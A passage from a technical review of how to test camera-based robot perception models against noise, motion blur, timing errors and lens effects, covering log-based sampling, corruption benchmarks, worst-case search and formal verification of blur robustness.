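| Exposure (ms) | Smear at 60 degrees a second (pixels) | SNR, well-lit surface | SNR, dim surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 31.5 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 22.2 | 3.7 |
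| 2.5 | 2.1 | 15.5 | 2.3 |
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 10.8 | 1.3 |

The well-lit surface gives 1,000 electrons in 10 milliseconds and the dim one gives 40. The SNR is less than half as high on the dim surface, because read noise doesn't shrink with the signal. Higher gain restores the brightness but not the SNR.

*Panoramas from Photons* (2023) shows that conventional feature matching finds fewer matches as either noise or blur increases, so the best exposure is long enough to limit noise and short enough to limit blur. *Multi-exposure HDR Imaging* (2026), a review, includes shadow detail and highlights in the tradeoff. An analyst can find the best exposure for a particular perception model by running the model on the same scene at each setting in the table, raising the gain to compensate for shorter exposures.

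Automatic exposure makes this choice on the robot. A simple controller lengthens the exposure up to a cap and then raises the gain. If a scene needs an exposure E at a gain of 1, the controller sets

τ = min(E, τ_max), g = E / τ

If exposure time is capped at 10 milliseconds, a corridor that needs 40 milliseconds gets 10 milliseconds and a gain of 4. The light level therefore determines both exposure time and gain, and a test that draws them separately produces many frames the camera would rarely or never take. For example, the corridor's settings would overexpose a hall that needs 1 millisecond by a factor of 40. This happens briefly when the robot drives out of the corridor into the hall, so the test should include such transitions about as often as the robot makes them.

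*Non-Uniform Exposure Imaging via Neuromorphic Shutter Control* (2024) proposes a shutter controller that reacts to motion in the scene, so exposure would depend on speed as well as light.

The simulated noise also has to follow the chosen settings. *TaCOS* (2024) calibrates its noise model on a physical camera and extends it to other exposure times and gains, but this extension needs checking. When Chen, Batagoda and Negrut (2025) calibrated a camera simulator in *DiffPhysCam*, their noise measurements at different settings did not fall on the single line that their model predicts. They fitted one setting and adjusted the result by eye. Their model uses one read-noise value for all gains, which may partly explain the mismatch.

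### Drawing settings from logs

The easiest way to keep the parameters consistent is to copy them from the robot's log. For each frame, the log should have a row with the exposure time, gain, white-balance gains, sensor temperature, speed, turning rate and time stamp. To perturb a single image, the analyst samples one row instead of sampling each column separately. To perturb a video, the analyst samples a run of consecutive rows, such as 150 for five seconds at 30 frames per second, which also preserves how the values change over time.

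The rows must match the clean images. A clip from a bright hall needs rows recorded in similar light, and the blur must match the movement between frames, or the image could move left while blurring vertically. Rendering the scene along the logged path keeps the blur and movement consistent. Jungerman and colleagues render each clean sequence once and apply the sensor effects separately, so an analyst can replay the same drive at 10 and 2.5 milliseconds without rendering it again.

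Neighbouring rows in a log are nearly alike, so the log contains less information than the same number of independent rows. Five minutes at 30 frames a second gives 9,000 rows. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.85 and falls geometrically with the gap between rows, those 9,000 rows estimate an average about as well as 730 independent ones. Twenty short drives in different places therefore provide more information than one long drive.

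### What lasts and what changes

| Cause | Change over time | How to simulate it |
|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion, lens blur, fixed-pattern noise | Almost none during a drive | One draw per simulated camera |
| Dark current, black level, focus | Slow drift with temperature | A logged temperature curve |
| Exposure, gain, white balance | Follow the scene, a few frames late | The log, or a copy of the controller |
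| Motion blur | Correlated over several frames | A stretch of gyroscope log |
| Shot noise and read noise | Independent in each frame | A new draw for every frame |

The last row applies to raw images. Elmquist and Negrut note that processing inside the camera can also correlate the noise over time.

A real camera's colours can vary even when its settings are fixed. *SimWeaver* (2026) tested three depth cameras of the same model with exposure, gain and white balance fixed by hand. The balance of red against green differed between the cameras by up to 39 of 256 levels. Two cameras kept their colours almost constant, but a change of scene or angle made the third's average red value vary over a range of 29 levels within five seconds. Calibration before the drive could remove the constant difference between cameras but not this variation.

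How long a disturbance lasts can matter more than how often it occurs. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of frames across a fleet of robots, and a tracker drops a track after five consecutive misses. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all five frames of a given run is 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. If the misses instead come from a bent lens mount that makes the detector fail in every frame on a tenth of the robots, the chance is 0.1, which is 10,000 times higher at the same overall miss rate.

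Motion blur falls between these extremes. If a miss in one frame gives an 80% chance of a miss in the next, the chance of missing all five frames in a given run is 0.1 · 0.8⁴, or about 0.04. At 30 frames a second, the tracker then loses the person about every four seconds, compared with about once an hour if misses were independent. Drawing new blur for every frame in a test would produce the hourly figure. Analysts should therefore record the lengths of failure runs as well as the average miss rate.

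Xu and colleagues tested their colour effects at constant severity and with severity that varied from frame to frame, and found varying severity harder overall. It raised SplaTAM-S's largest error from 1.6 to 4.5 centimetres but hardly changed CO-SLAM's average error. A program that builds a map has to reconcile frames that look different, while a tracker that waits for one good frame benefits from variation.

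*Instant Video Models* (2025) measures stability across a video as the negative of the average difference between predictions for consecutive frames. A detector that misses a motionless person in every frame is perfectly stable by this measure, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of accuracy.

### Late, missing and mismatched frames

Timing errors leave each image unchanged but associate it with the wrong time. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* notes that simulators often neglect latency. These errors are simple to model. A delay δ replaces x(t) with x(t − δ), a dropped frame leaves a gap or repeats the previous frame, and desynchronisation pairs a colour image from time t with a depth image from t + δ.

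When the example camera turns at 60 degrees a second, a delay of one frame shifts its picture by 28 pixels, or 35 centimetres at a distance of 10 metres. If the delay is constant, software can correct for it, and the analyst only needs to model the error that remains, as with lens correction.

Exposure can also create a timing error. If the camera timestamps each frame at the start of its exposure, lengthening the exposure from 2 to 10 milliseconds moves the middle of the exposure 4 milliseconds further from the timestamp. At the same turning speed, the image moves 3.4 pixels in those 4 milliseconds.

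Dropped frames make objects jump further between the frames a tracker receives. A person half a metre wide who walks across the view at 1.5 m/s, 4 metres away, moves 10 pixels between frames, so consecutive bounding boxes have an intersection over union of 82%. After four dropped frames, the person has moved 50 pixels and the overlap is 33%, so a tracker that requires 50% starts a new track. An overloaded computer tends to drop several frames in a row, so a test should drop them in bursts.

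For colour and depth video, Xu and colleagues found that desynchronisation degraded CO-SLAM, SplaTAM-S and GO-SLAM less than it degraded other programs, and did not change the ranking of the best programs. It had a larger effect in their mixed test, where it raised GO-SLAM's error from 40 to 63 centimetres.

### Certificates for models that read several frames

A certificate for single images doesn't cover a model that reads several frames at once, because one disturbed frame affects several predictions. Kumar, Sadasivan and Feizi (2023), in *Provable Robustness for Streaming Models with a Sliding Window*, prove a bound for models that read the last w items of a stream. The model first adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each item. If Z is its average performance on the clean stream and Z_ε its worst average performance on a disturbed one, then

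|Z − Z_ε| ≤ w · ψ(ε), ψ(ε) = erf( ε / (2√2 σ) )

where ε is the average size of the disturbance per item, measured as ordinary Euclidean distance. The added noise makes slightly different items hard to tell apart, so changing one item by ε changes the expected performance of one prediction by at most ψ(ε). Each item appears in at most w windows, which gives the factor w. The length of the stream doesn't matter.

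For ε = 0.1σ, ψ is 0.04. A model that reads two items can lose at most 8 percentage points, and one that reads five can lose at most 20. With 25 items, the bound reaches 100 percentage points and no longer limits the loss.

Kumar and colleagues tested the bound on speech and wearable motion sensors, and it is poorly suited to cameras. Even if σ is 0.5, half the range from black to white, the 8-point guarantee requires an ε of 0.05. That is only enough to change one colour value in the whole frame by 13 levels. The one-pixel shift of a black door frame against a white wall has an ε of about 66. The guarantee also covers only the average, so a detector that drops from 90% to 82% could have all its extra misses in consecutive frames and lose the track.

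Later work considers which disturbances of a stream are physically possible. Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, studied a network at CERN that classifies sliding windows of two radiation signals. They model the disturbance as a shared part plus an independent part for each signal. In a stereo camera, vibration would belong to the shared part and shot noise to the independent parts. They also require windows to contain the same disturbed values where they overlap, so a camera frame would not be blurred in one window and sharp in the next.

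Under these rules, a single disturbance made the network misclassify a whole stretch of neighbouring windows. This was an attack on one recording, so it proves that such failures exist but doesn't certify anything. Certification is difficult here because the software rescales each window by its own mean and standard deviation, which many verifiers can't handle.

The rescaling also made a simpler attack look more effective than it was. When the attack changed the rescaled values directly, the network appeared to withstand it on only 9.5% of the windows. The figure rose to 76.7% when Fink and colleagues checked the same disturbances against the real processing and the allowed noise, because many of the disturbances could not occur.

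### Checking the combined model against recordings

To validate the whole chain, an analyst can record a drive with logging on and keep that recording out of the calibration. A second, slow drive along the same route, in good light and with short exposures, supplies nearly clean frames. The analyst applies the combined model to these frames, using the settings logged on the first drive, and compares the result with the first recording. The first check is whether noise at each brightness and the width of blurred edges match. TheSecond is whether the perception model's miss rate and the lengths of its runs of consecutive failures match. If everything matches except the run lengths, the simulated disturbances probably change too fast or too slowly.

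If the simulation averages video frames, the comparison has to include real long exposures. *Long Exposure Localization in Darkness Using Consumer Cameras* averaged 150 frames to imitate a 10-second exposure, then repeated the trials with real exposures because averaging gives a smoother signal.

A simulator can also match measurements for the wrong reason. For *DiffPhysCam*, Chen and colleagues photographed a spinning black-and-white disk at three speeds and six exposure times. With an ideal camera, brightness falls from 90% to 10% over 80% of the angle that the disk turns during the exposure. The measured transitions were 3 to 8% wider in all 18 cases, so this simple formula works well. Yet the simulator matched the measurements only after the researchers made its exposure 28% longer than the real one. That correction probably compensates for a fault in the simulator rather than a property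 of the camera, so it may fail on a different scene.

Jungerman and colleagues compared several simulated sensors with real ones. For an event camera, the simulated number of brightness increases was within 1.5% of the real number, and decreases were within 5.8%. These totals could match even if the simulated events occurred at the wrong times. All their tests were open-loop, meaning that the robot's reactions had no effect on what it saw next. A robot that loses sight of a person may keep turning, which blurs the next frame as well. Only a closed-loop test can reproduce that effect.

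A 2022 study by Elmquist and colleagues is an older guide to which components deserve the most effort. It found that large-scale changes mattered more than noise. The study used YOLOv5 Nano, a small detector, to find traffic cones in a laboratory and in simulated copies of it. For a detector trained on real images, leaving out lens distortion changed the results most. For detectors trained in simulation, correct white balance did the most harm, because the real camera's images had a colour cast that the corrected simulation lacked. Demosaicing barely mattered. A network that restyled whole simulated images brought them closer to reality than any camera component did.

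Lens shape and colour are therefore sensible places to start in good light. But the study did not vary motion blur or rolling shutter, and its noise had a standard deviation of only about 2.5 levels. The noise in the example camera's brightened dark frames is five to ten times as strong.

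## Testing a model by sampling and by worst-case search

Once the perturbation model matches recordings, an analyst can sample its settings at random to estimate how often the perception model fails, or search for the setting that degrades its performance most. Both methods only require running the perception model, so they work on networks of any size.

### Running a sampled test

In each trial, the analyst picks a clean image x, draws parameters θ from a log or a distribution, computes x' = T(x; θ), runs the model and marks the output as a pass or a failure. The pass rule has to suit the task and stay fixed, for example "the detector finds the person with a box overlap of at least 50%". If k of n trials fail, the estimated failure rate is p = k/n. The Wilson formula gives a 95% confidence interval that also works for rates near zero:

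( p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n ), with z = 1.96

A useful report lists failures against a physical quantity. The table shows invented results for the example camera turning at 60 degrees a second. Every row uses the same 1,000 independent images.

| Exposure (ms) | Smear (pixels) | People missed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1.0 | 20 | 1.3 to 3.1% |
| 2.5 | 2.1 | 26 | 1.8 to 3.8% |
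| 5 | 4.2 | 61 | 4.8 to 7.8% |
| 10 | 8.4 | 184 | 16.1 to 20.9% |

The detector clearly gets worse beyond 2.5 milliseconds. Up to 2.5 milliseconds, the intervals overlap, and the best comparison is to count the images whose result changed between exposures. Suppose 9 images failed only at 2.5 milliseconds and 3 only at 1.25. If exposure made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15% of the time, so the test has not shown a difference.

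If 70, 20, 8 and 2% of the robot's logged frames fall in these four rows, the overall miss rate is 2.8%, which doesn't show the 18% miss rate at the longest exposure. With the full table, an engineer whose robot works in darker buildings can reweight the rows without rerunning the test. The low-light detection study by Pais and colleagues also allows this, because it gives scores for each electron count.

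When no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate p is the solution of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, where n is the number of trials. This limit is close to 3/n, so for 3,000 trials it is 0.1%. A single failure in 3,000 trials raises it to 0.16%. Showing that a model fails less than once in 100,000 frames takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

The formula assumes independent trials, but neighbouring video frames are not independent. If their failures are as strongly correlated as the log rows in the earlier example, 3,000 consecutive frames provide only as much information as about 240 independent ones, and the limit rises from 0.1% to about 1.2%. Applying 3,000 random settings to 30 photographs has a similar weakness, because it tests many settings but gives little evidence about new corridors. Drawing a new image for each setting is better. If there are too few images,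 the analyst can compute the interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole images or whole drives.

### ImageNet-C and the dispute about it

Most tests of this kind descend from ImageNet-C, a benchmark introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019). It applies 15 computer-generated corruptions to the ImageNet validation photographs at five severities each, for 75 test conditions. Three corruptions are noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four are blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and the rest imitate weather or digital processing. OpticsBench used ImageNet-C's disk blur to match its severities.

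Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares each classifier with AlexNet, an older network:

CE_c = ( E_1,c + … + E_5,c ) / ( A_1,c + … + A_5,c )

E is the classifier's error rate on corruption c at each severity, and A is AlexNet's. The average over all 15 corruptions, in percent, is the mean corruption error, or mCE. ResNet-50, a later network, had an mCE of 76.7, so it made roughly three quarters as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images. On clean images it made 55% as many. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a version of mCE that subtracts the clean error first, and by that measure robustness had barely changed from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

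An mCE is hard to apply to a particular robot because the severities have no physical units. The noise also acts on finished images instead of raw sensor values, and saving those images as JPEG files then compresses the noise slightly. Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average accuracy over corruptions at roughly their real-world frequency, but the mCE weights all 15 equally, so snow and frost make up two fifteenths of the score even for an indoor robot.

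Kamann and Rother, in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, considered ImageNet-C's corruptions unrealistic and added their own: noise computed in linear colour values, blur from a lens-design program, and barrel distortion. They tested networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The best version of their main network scored 78.6 out of 100 on clean images. It scored 60.9 with ImageNet-C's defocus blur and 76.4 with the lens-design blur. With ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise it scored 14.9, and with their own noise 50.2. The two versions of each corruption were not matched in strength, so part of each gap may exist only because the realistic version was milder.

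The results also show that robustness to one lens effect poorly predicts robustness to another. GSCNN, the network with the best clean score, dropped only from 80.9 to 80.3 with the lens-design blur but fell to 42.7 with barrel distortion, where the main network still scored 71.0.

A newer objection, from Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) in *LAION-C*, is that models trained on web images have already seen blur and JPEG artefacts, so a high score no longer shows that they can handle something new. They propose testing with six unfamiliar distortions instead. This objection matters less for a robot. If the robot's images will be blurred, it helps that the model has learned to handle blur from its training data. But the score isn't evidence of how the model will handle disturbances that weren't tested.

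Synthetic corruptions are easy to produce, repeatable and the same for everyone, and there is some evidence that they predict real performance. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) compared street-scene networks on ImageNet-C's corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in adverse conditions. The average scores correlated very strongly, and each network's score on its worst corruption predicted the real results even better. But a strong correlation only means that the networks rank similarly on both sets, and networks that are better overall will do well on both. It doesn't give the failure rate of any network, so it doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that researchers don't need to collect such images in the wild.

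Some researchers capture disturbances with a real camera instead of simulating them. For ImageNet-ES, *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) took 202,000 pictures of 2,000 existing images, varying the light, sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The settings have physical units and the noise is real. But the subjects are still, so a slow shutter brightens the pictures without adding the motion blur that a robot's camera would record.

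Corruption benchmarks are a sensible way to cut twenty candidate models down to three. The final choice should be based on a test that uses the ranges of distortion, blur and noise measured on the robot.

### Detectors that accept any object name

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy et al., 2026) tested six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which find whatever object a user names, on everyday photographs degraded by pixelation, motion blur and simulated air turbulence. Pixelation is the easiest of the three to relate to a physical quantity. At severity s, the software shrinks the image by a factor of 2ˢ in each direction and then enlarges it again. At severity 3, a person 4 metres from the example camera appears with only as much detail as a person 32 metres away, but stays the same size in the image.

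| Detector | Clean mAP | Pixelated mAP | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLEE-Pro | 61.7 | 51.8 | 84% |
| MM-GDINO-L | 53.0 | 37.6 | 71% |
| GLIP-T | 46.6 | 26.2 | 56% |
| YOLO-Worldv2-L | 45.4 | 10.1 | 22% |

GLIP-T and YOLO-World performed almost equally on clean images, but GLIP-T detected far more objects in pixelated ones. Across all the detectors, robustness to motion blur had a correlation of 0.77 with model size but only 0.42 with the amount of training data. Detectors with similarly designed vision networks had similar robustness, regardless of the rest of the system.

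The share of its clean score that a detector keeps can mislead when the clean score is low. One version of the detector FIBER-B, retrained for a different task, fell from 15.5 on clean images to 10.9 on pixelated ones, so it kept 70%. The original kept only 62%, but it scored 30.8 on pixelated images, almost three times as high. A report should always give both the clean and the pixelated score.

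Measured robustness also depends on the test images. At severity 4, detectors kept about 60% of their score on the ODinW-13 collection, nearly twice the share they kept on the everyday photographs. Only about 10% of the objects in ODinW-13 are very small, compared with 42% in the everyday photographs, and detection degrades most for small objects. If a robot has to notice people at 30 metres, testing its detector on images full of close-up objects will make it look safer than it is.

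### Robot models under noise and blur

Vision-language-action models are robot models that follow written instructions. Most published tests of these models use LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, but they define noise and blur so differently that their results can't be compared directly.

Guo and colleagues tested the model π0 with what they call motion blur, though it is a mild round Gaussian blur, and found that its success rate fell only from 96.0% to 93.7%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 70 out of 255 levels lowered it to 51.4%, and setting 10% of the pixels to black or white lowered it to 20.8%. The Gaussian noise is nearly three times as strong as the worst in the example camera's brightened dark frames, and 10% of that camera's pixels would be 92,160 dead pixels. After training that included these disturbances, success rose to 93.8% in both cases.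 This shows that training can fix a known weakness, but not that an ordinary camera would have exposed it.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that under sensor noise, OpenVLA had an average success rate of 15.2%, and OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version, had 75.8%. OpenVLA-OFT's results varied widely by type of task. It succeeded on 96.3% of tasks about spatial relations but only 63.5% of long tasks, where an early mistake can affect more of the later steps.

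*VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* groups its five image effects under "noise", although they include motion blur and fog. The newer model π0.5 succeeded in 93.5% of trials with these effects but in only 48.5% when the camera viewed the scene from a new position. Adjusting 4.7 million of the model's parameters with one demonstration per task raised success from new camera positions to 90.8%. For this model, a camera knocked out of position may therefore be a bigger danger than a grainy image, though adapting the model afterwards is fairly easy.

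*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test and the most precisely specified. It ran seven models through 22 disturbances at three strengths, with 200 attempts at each strength. The motion blur kernels are 5, 9 or 15 pixels long in random directions, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.6, 7.7 or 12.8 levels. The table gives the success rates in percent for five of the models.

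| Model | Clean | Noise, 2.6 levels | Noise, 12.8 levels | Blur, 5 pixels | Blur, 9 pixels | Blur, 15 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 70.0 | 65.0 | 34.5 | 0.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92.5 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 95.0 | 66.0 | 63.5 | 63.0 | 63.5 | 53.0 |
| TBD-VLA | 95.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 66.5 | 64.5 |
| UniVLA | 79.0 | 57.0 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

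With 200 attempts, a success rate of 65% has an interval from 58 to 71%, so the small differences within the TBD-VLA row could easily be chance. The drop in π0.5's success rate between 5 and 15 pixels of blur is far too large to be chance. If a robot's software shrinks the example camera's frame to 320 pixels wide, 5 pixels of blur corresponds to an exposure of 24 milliseconds at a turning speed of 60 degrees a second. Blur of 15 pixels would take 72 milliseconds, more than twice what the frame rate allows, so this camera can't produce the blur in the last column at that speed.

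The drop from the clean column to the mildest settings is suspicious. Noise of 2.6 levels is hardly visible, yet π0.5 loses 23 points. Its success rate falls about as far with JPEG compression at quality 90 (to 74.5%) and with a slightly reworded instruction (to 71.0%). It succeeds in 75.5% of attempts with one irrelevant object in the scene, but in 93.0% with five. Such different and mostly tiny changes are unlikely to do the same damage, so something else probably differed between the clean and disturbed runs, especially since π0.5 did so much better with the image effects in *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*. It is therefore safer to compare the strengths with one another than with the clean column. Running the complete perturbation code at zero strength and checking that the model's success rate matches the clean one would catch this kind of fault.

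*StableVLA* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses corruptions from ImageNet-C. On LIBERO's object-handling tasks, a small model, VLA-Adapter, scored 96.8% on clean images. Averaged over 18 corruptions, its score fell to 71.0% at severity 3 and 29.3% at severity 5. Replacing the part that passes visual features to the language model raised the severity 5 score to 70.2%.

The tests also included a real robot, with ten trials per task and setting. In a pick-and-place task, π0.5 succeeded in all ten trials with a clean lens and in nine of ten with oil on it. The intervals for these success rates (72 to 100% and 60 to 98%) overlap, so the single failure is no evidence that oil did any harm. Digital noise cut success to 11 of 30 trials across three severities (22 to 54%), which is a clear effect despite the small sample.

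### Searching for the worst setting

A search works best with an error E(θ) that changes gradually with θ, such as the distance between the predicted and true positions, because a result of only "found" or "missed" doesn't show which direction to try next.

With one or two parameters, a fine grid is often enough. But testing 100 values for each of five lens coefficients requires 10 billion runs, which would take nearly four months at 1,000 runs a second. The number of draws a random search needs depends on the size of the failing region instead of the number of parameters. In the earlier invented example, where the detector fails on 1.1% of the exposure range, about 270 random draws have a 95% chance of finding a failure.

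Gradient search calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error, then adjusts the parameters to increase it. In 2020, researchers used this method to create adversarial motion blur, choosing movements of an object and its background that made a classifier fail. The blur looked natural, but because an optimiser chose the movements, the results do not measure how often a real camera would record such blur.

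Whatever the search method, the random noise should stay the same throughout a search. Otherwise the search may select a setting because of one unlucky draw. After the search, the analyst can test the selected setting with new noise. The search range should also exclude impossible combinations of parameters, as the ellipse for lens coefficients does.

### Landing an aircraft with a rolled camera

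In *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (August 2026), Theau and Ducoffe compared three search methods on a system that helps an aircraft land when satellite navigation or radio guidance fails. A detector, YOLOv8-Pose, finds the four corners of the runway in a camera image. A geometric solver then calculates the aircraft's position from the corners' known coordinates and their locations in the image.

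The tests varied the camera's roll over ranges from ±2 to ±30 degrees, and some also varied the picture's contrast. Ordinary crosswinds and light turbulence cause up to 5 degrees of roll, and airliners rarely bank by more than 30. Rolling the camera doesn't move the aircraft, so the correct position stays the same. The empty corners of each rotated image were filled with a reflection of the picture so that black borders wouldn't affect the results.

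The error E is the distance between the estimated and true positions, and anything over 1,000 metres counts as a failure. If the detector finds no runway, the solver can't run, and the error is set at 5,000 metres. The 1,000-metre threshold is loose. The typical error with unperturbed images was about 200 metres, and an error of 900 metres would still pass at a distance of 2,600 metres. The score also treats a missed runway like a badly wrong position, although the aircraft's software can detect a missed runway but may accept a wrong position as correct.

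The gradient method needs a differentiable solver, so Theau and Ducoffe substituted one and checked it on 1,000 images. Its median error was 238 metres, compared with 201 metres for the standard solver, but it had some very large outliers. Theau and Ducoffe then ran the three methods on 100 images.

Gradient search did no better than random sampling when only the roll varied, and worse when roll and contrast varied together. With roll up to 10 degrees and contrast between 0.7 and 1.4 times normal, the median error it found stalled at around 500 metres, so an engineer who relied on it would have judged the system much safer than it was. Theau and Ducoffe blame the shape of the error function, whose many small peaks trap a method that only moves uphill. The fixed penalty for a missed runway probably makes this worse, since a constant gives the search no slope to follow.

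The third method, GeoRobust, was the most successful at every roll range. In the test with roll and contrast, it pushed the median error past 1,000 metres within two seconds per image. At the widest ranges, it made almost every image fail. Allowing about 15 degrees of roll was enough to make over 90% of the images fail at distances below 2,600 metres, while longer distances required around 30 degrees.

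GeoRobust builds on an algorithm called DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles". DIRECT assumes that the error is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most some constant L per unit of parameter change. If a rectangle of settings has its centre at c and its corners at a distance r from c, then no setting inside it can have an error above

E(c) + L · r

The Lipschitz constant L is unknown, so in each round DIRECT selects every rectangle that would have the highest bound for at least one value of L. A large L favours big, unexplored rectangles, and a small L favours those with a high error at the centre. DIRECT splits the selected rectangles into thirds, measures the error at the new centres and repeats. It therefore keeps exploring while it searches more finely around the highest errors it has found.

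Over a roll range of ±15 degrees, the selected regions shrank to less than 20% of the range within ten rounds. Theau and Ducoffe describe the other 80% as safe and suggest that a verifier could concentrate on the selected regions. However, DIRECT has only set the other regions aside, and ten rounds don't prove them safe. Suppose it splits the range into thirds and measures errors of 300 metres at −10 degrees, 200 at 0 and 600 at +10. All three intervals are equally wide, so the middle one can't have the highest bound for any L, and DIRECT doesn't select it. The worst error could still lie inside it. Showing that the middle interval is safe would require proof that L is at most 160 metres per degree, because the interval extends 5 degrees from its centre, where the error is 800 metres below the threshold. DIRECT eventually finds the true maximum because it returns to neglected regions in later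 rounds.

Even eventual success depends on three conditions:

- The system selects the same detection for every setting in the range.
- The detected corners move by a limited amount when the setting changes slightly.
- The corners never form an arrangement in which the solver becomes unstable.

A missed runway breaks the first condition because the error then jumps to 5,000 metres. The theory is therefore weakest around some of the failures that the search is meant to find. Those failures are still real, and anyone can retest each one at its roll angle and contrast.

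### Choosing between sampling and search

The choice mostly follows from how long a disturbance lasts. Sampling suits noise and most motion blur, while search suits lens coefficients, camera angles and anything else that persists or that the logs cover poorly. For a robot with both, the analyst can search over the lasting parameters φ and sample the changing ones η:

maximise over φ: probability that the model fails on T(x; φ, η)

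If an analyst tests 200 lens settings with 100 noisy frames each, the highest failure rate will be partly luck. Even if every setting had a true failure rate of 5%, the worst one would typically appear to have a rate of about 12%. The analyst should therefore retest the worst few settings with several thousand new frames. Gradient search is worth trying because it is fast, but if it does no better than random sampling with the same number of runs, that isn't evidence that the model is safe.

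Neither sampling nor worst-case search can prove that no failure exists; that requires a certificate. If the detector fails only in a window a thousandth as wide as the exposure range, for example, 3,000 random exposures still have a 5% chance of missing it.

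## Proving robustness to blur and noise

A verifier can rule out failures between the tested settings because it calculates with ranges of values instead of single images. The analyst supplies a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the output, such as the score for "person" staying above the score for "empty corridor". The verifier calculates the range of values each number inside the network can take for inputs in that set.

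### Bounds, splitting and three outcomes

Many networks alternate weighted sums with a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For both operations, we can easily compute the range of the output from the ranges of the inputs. For example, if a lies between 0 and 1 and b between 2 and 3, then b − a lies between 1 and 3. Bound propagation repeats this calculation layer by layer to get a range that is sure to contain the network's output.

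The range is often too wide to be useful. Take a toy network with one input z between 0 and 1 and two hidden values, h1 = ReLU(z) and h2 = ReLU(1 − z). Its margin, the "person" score minus the "corridor" score, is

m = h1 + h2 − 0.4

Since h1 and h2 always add up to 1, the margin h1 + h2 − 0.4 is 0.6 and the network is right for every z. But h1 and h2 each range from 0 to 1, so simple interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 0 + 0 − 0.4 = −0.4. That bound allows both values to be zero at once, which no z can produce.

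Splitting the input range at z = 0.5 fixes this. For z between 0 and 0.5, h2 is at least 0.5, so the margin is at least 0.1. For z between 0.5 and 1, h1 gives the same bound, so the margin is at least 0.1 over the whole range.

Better verifiers keep each hidden value as a linear formula in the input, which would solve the toy example without a split. They still lose precision at any ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive. If that input ranges from −1 to 3, the verifier encloses the ReLU's graph between straight lines, and the upper line gives 0.75 at zero, where the ReLU gives 0. These errors build up over the layers. The verifier can remove one of these errors by splitting the neuron, which means treating its negative and positive cases separately. Brückner and Lomuscio (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*,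 note that splitting the input works best when there are few inputs. Halving every input once gives 2 pieces for one input, 16 for four and over a million for twenty.

A verifier run ends with a proof of robustness, a counterexample or no answer. A run with no answer has usually timed out, which isn't evidence for or against robustness. Tables of results often label a proof "UNSAT" and a counterexample "SAT", because the verifier searches for an input that satisfies the condition that the network fails. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it.

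Size is the main obstacle to proving robustness. In *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) note that exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so the running time can rise steeply as networks grow. They write that even basic bound propagation may need over 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a YOLO detector with 640 by 640 colour images.

### Blur as a layer with one input

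*DeepCert*, the toolkit by Paterson and colleagues, proved robustness only to haze and left blur to ordinary testing. Brückner and Lomuscio found a simple way to bring blur within a verifier's reach. They write the blur kernel as K = A · z + B, where A and B are fixed grids of numbers and z sets the strength of the blur. Convolution is linear, so for an image I,

I * K = (I * A) · z + I * B

The analyst computes I * A and I * B once, with ordinary software, and uses them as the weights and bias of a new first layer whose only input is z. Any standard verifier can process the extended network, and a query about a 224 by 224 colour image has one input instead of 150,528.

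For a 3 by 3 kernel that smears along the diagonal from top right to bottom left, z = 0 should leave the image alone and z = 1 should average three pixels. With semicolons between the rows, this gives

A = [0, 0, 1/3; 0, −2/3, 0; 1/3, 0, 0]

B = [0, 0, 0; 0, 1, 0; 0, 0, 0]

K = [0, 0, z/3; 0, 1 − 2z/3, 0; z/3, 0, 0]

The entries of A sum to 0 and those of B to 1, so the kernel's weights sum to 1 for every z and the blur preserves brightness. A pixel of value 0.9 with diagonal neighbours of 0.1 and 0.2 becomes 0.9 − 0.5z. At z = 1 it reaches 0.4, the average of the three values.

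Brückner and Lomuscio tested the method on small networks that read handwritten digits (28 by 28 pixels) and on several networks for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. The largest network was a ResNet18 with 11.7 million parameters. The table gives the number of cases proved for all z from 0 to 1.

| Kernel size | Digits, horizontal (of 45) | Digits, vertical | Digits, diagonal | Photos, horizontal (of 50) | Photos, vertical | Photos, diagonal |
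|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 44 | 44 | 42 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| 5 | 44 | 42 | 31 | 34 | 30 | 23 |
| 7 | 39 | 33 | 22 | 21 | 24 | 19 |
| 9 | 36 | 26 | 13 | 17 | 19 | 21 |

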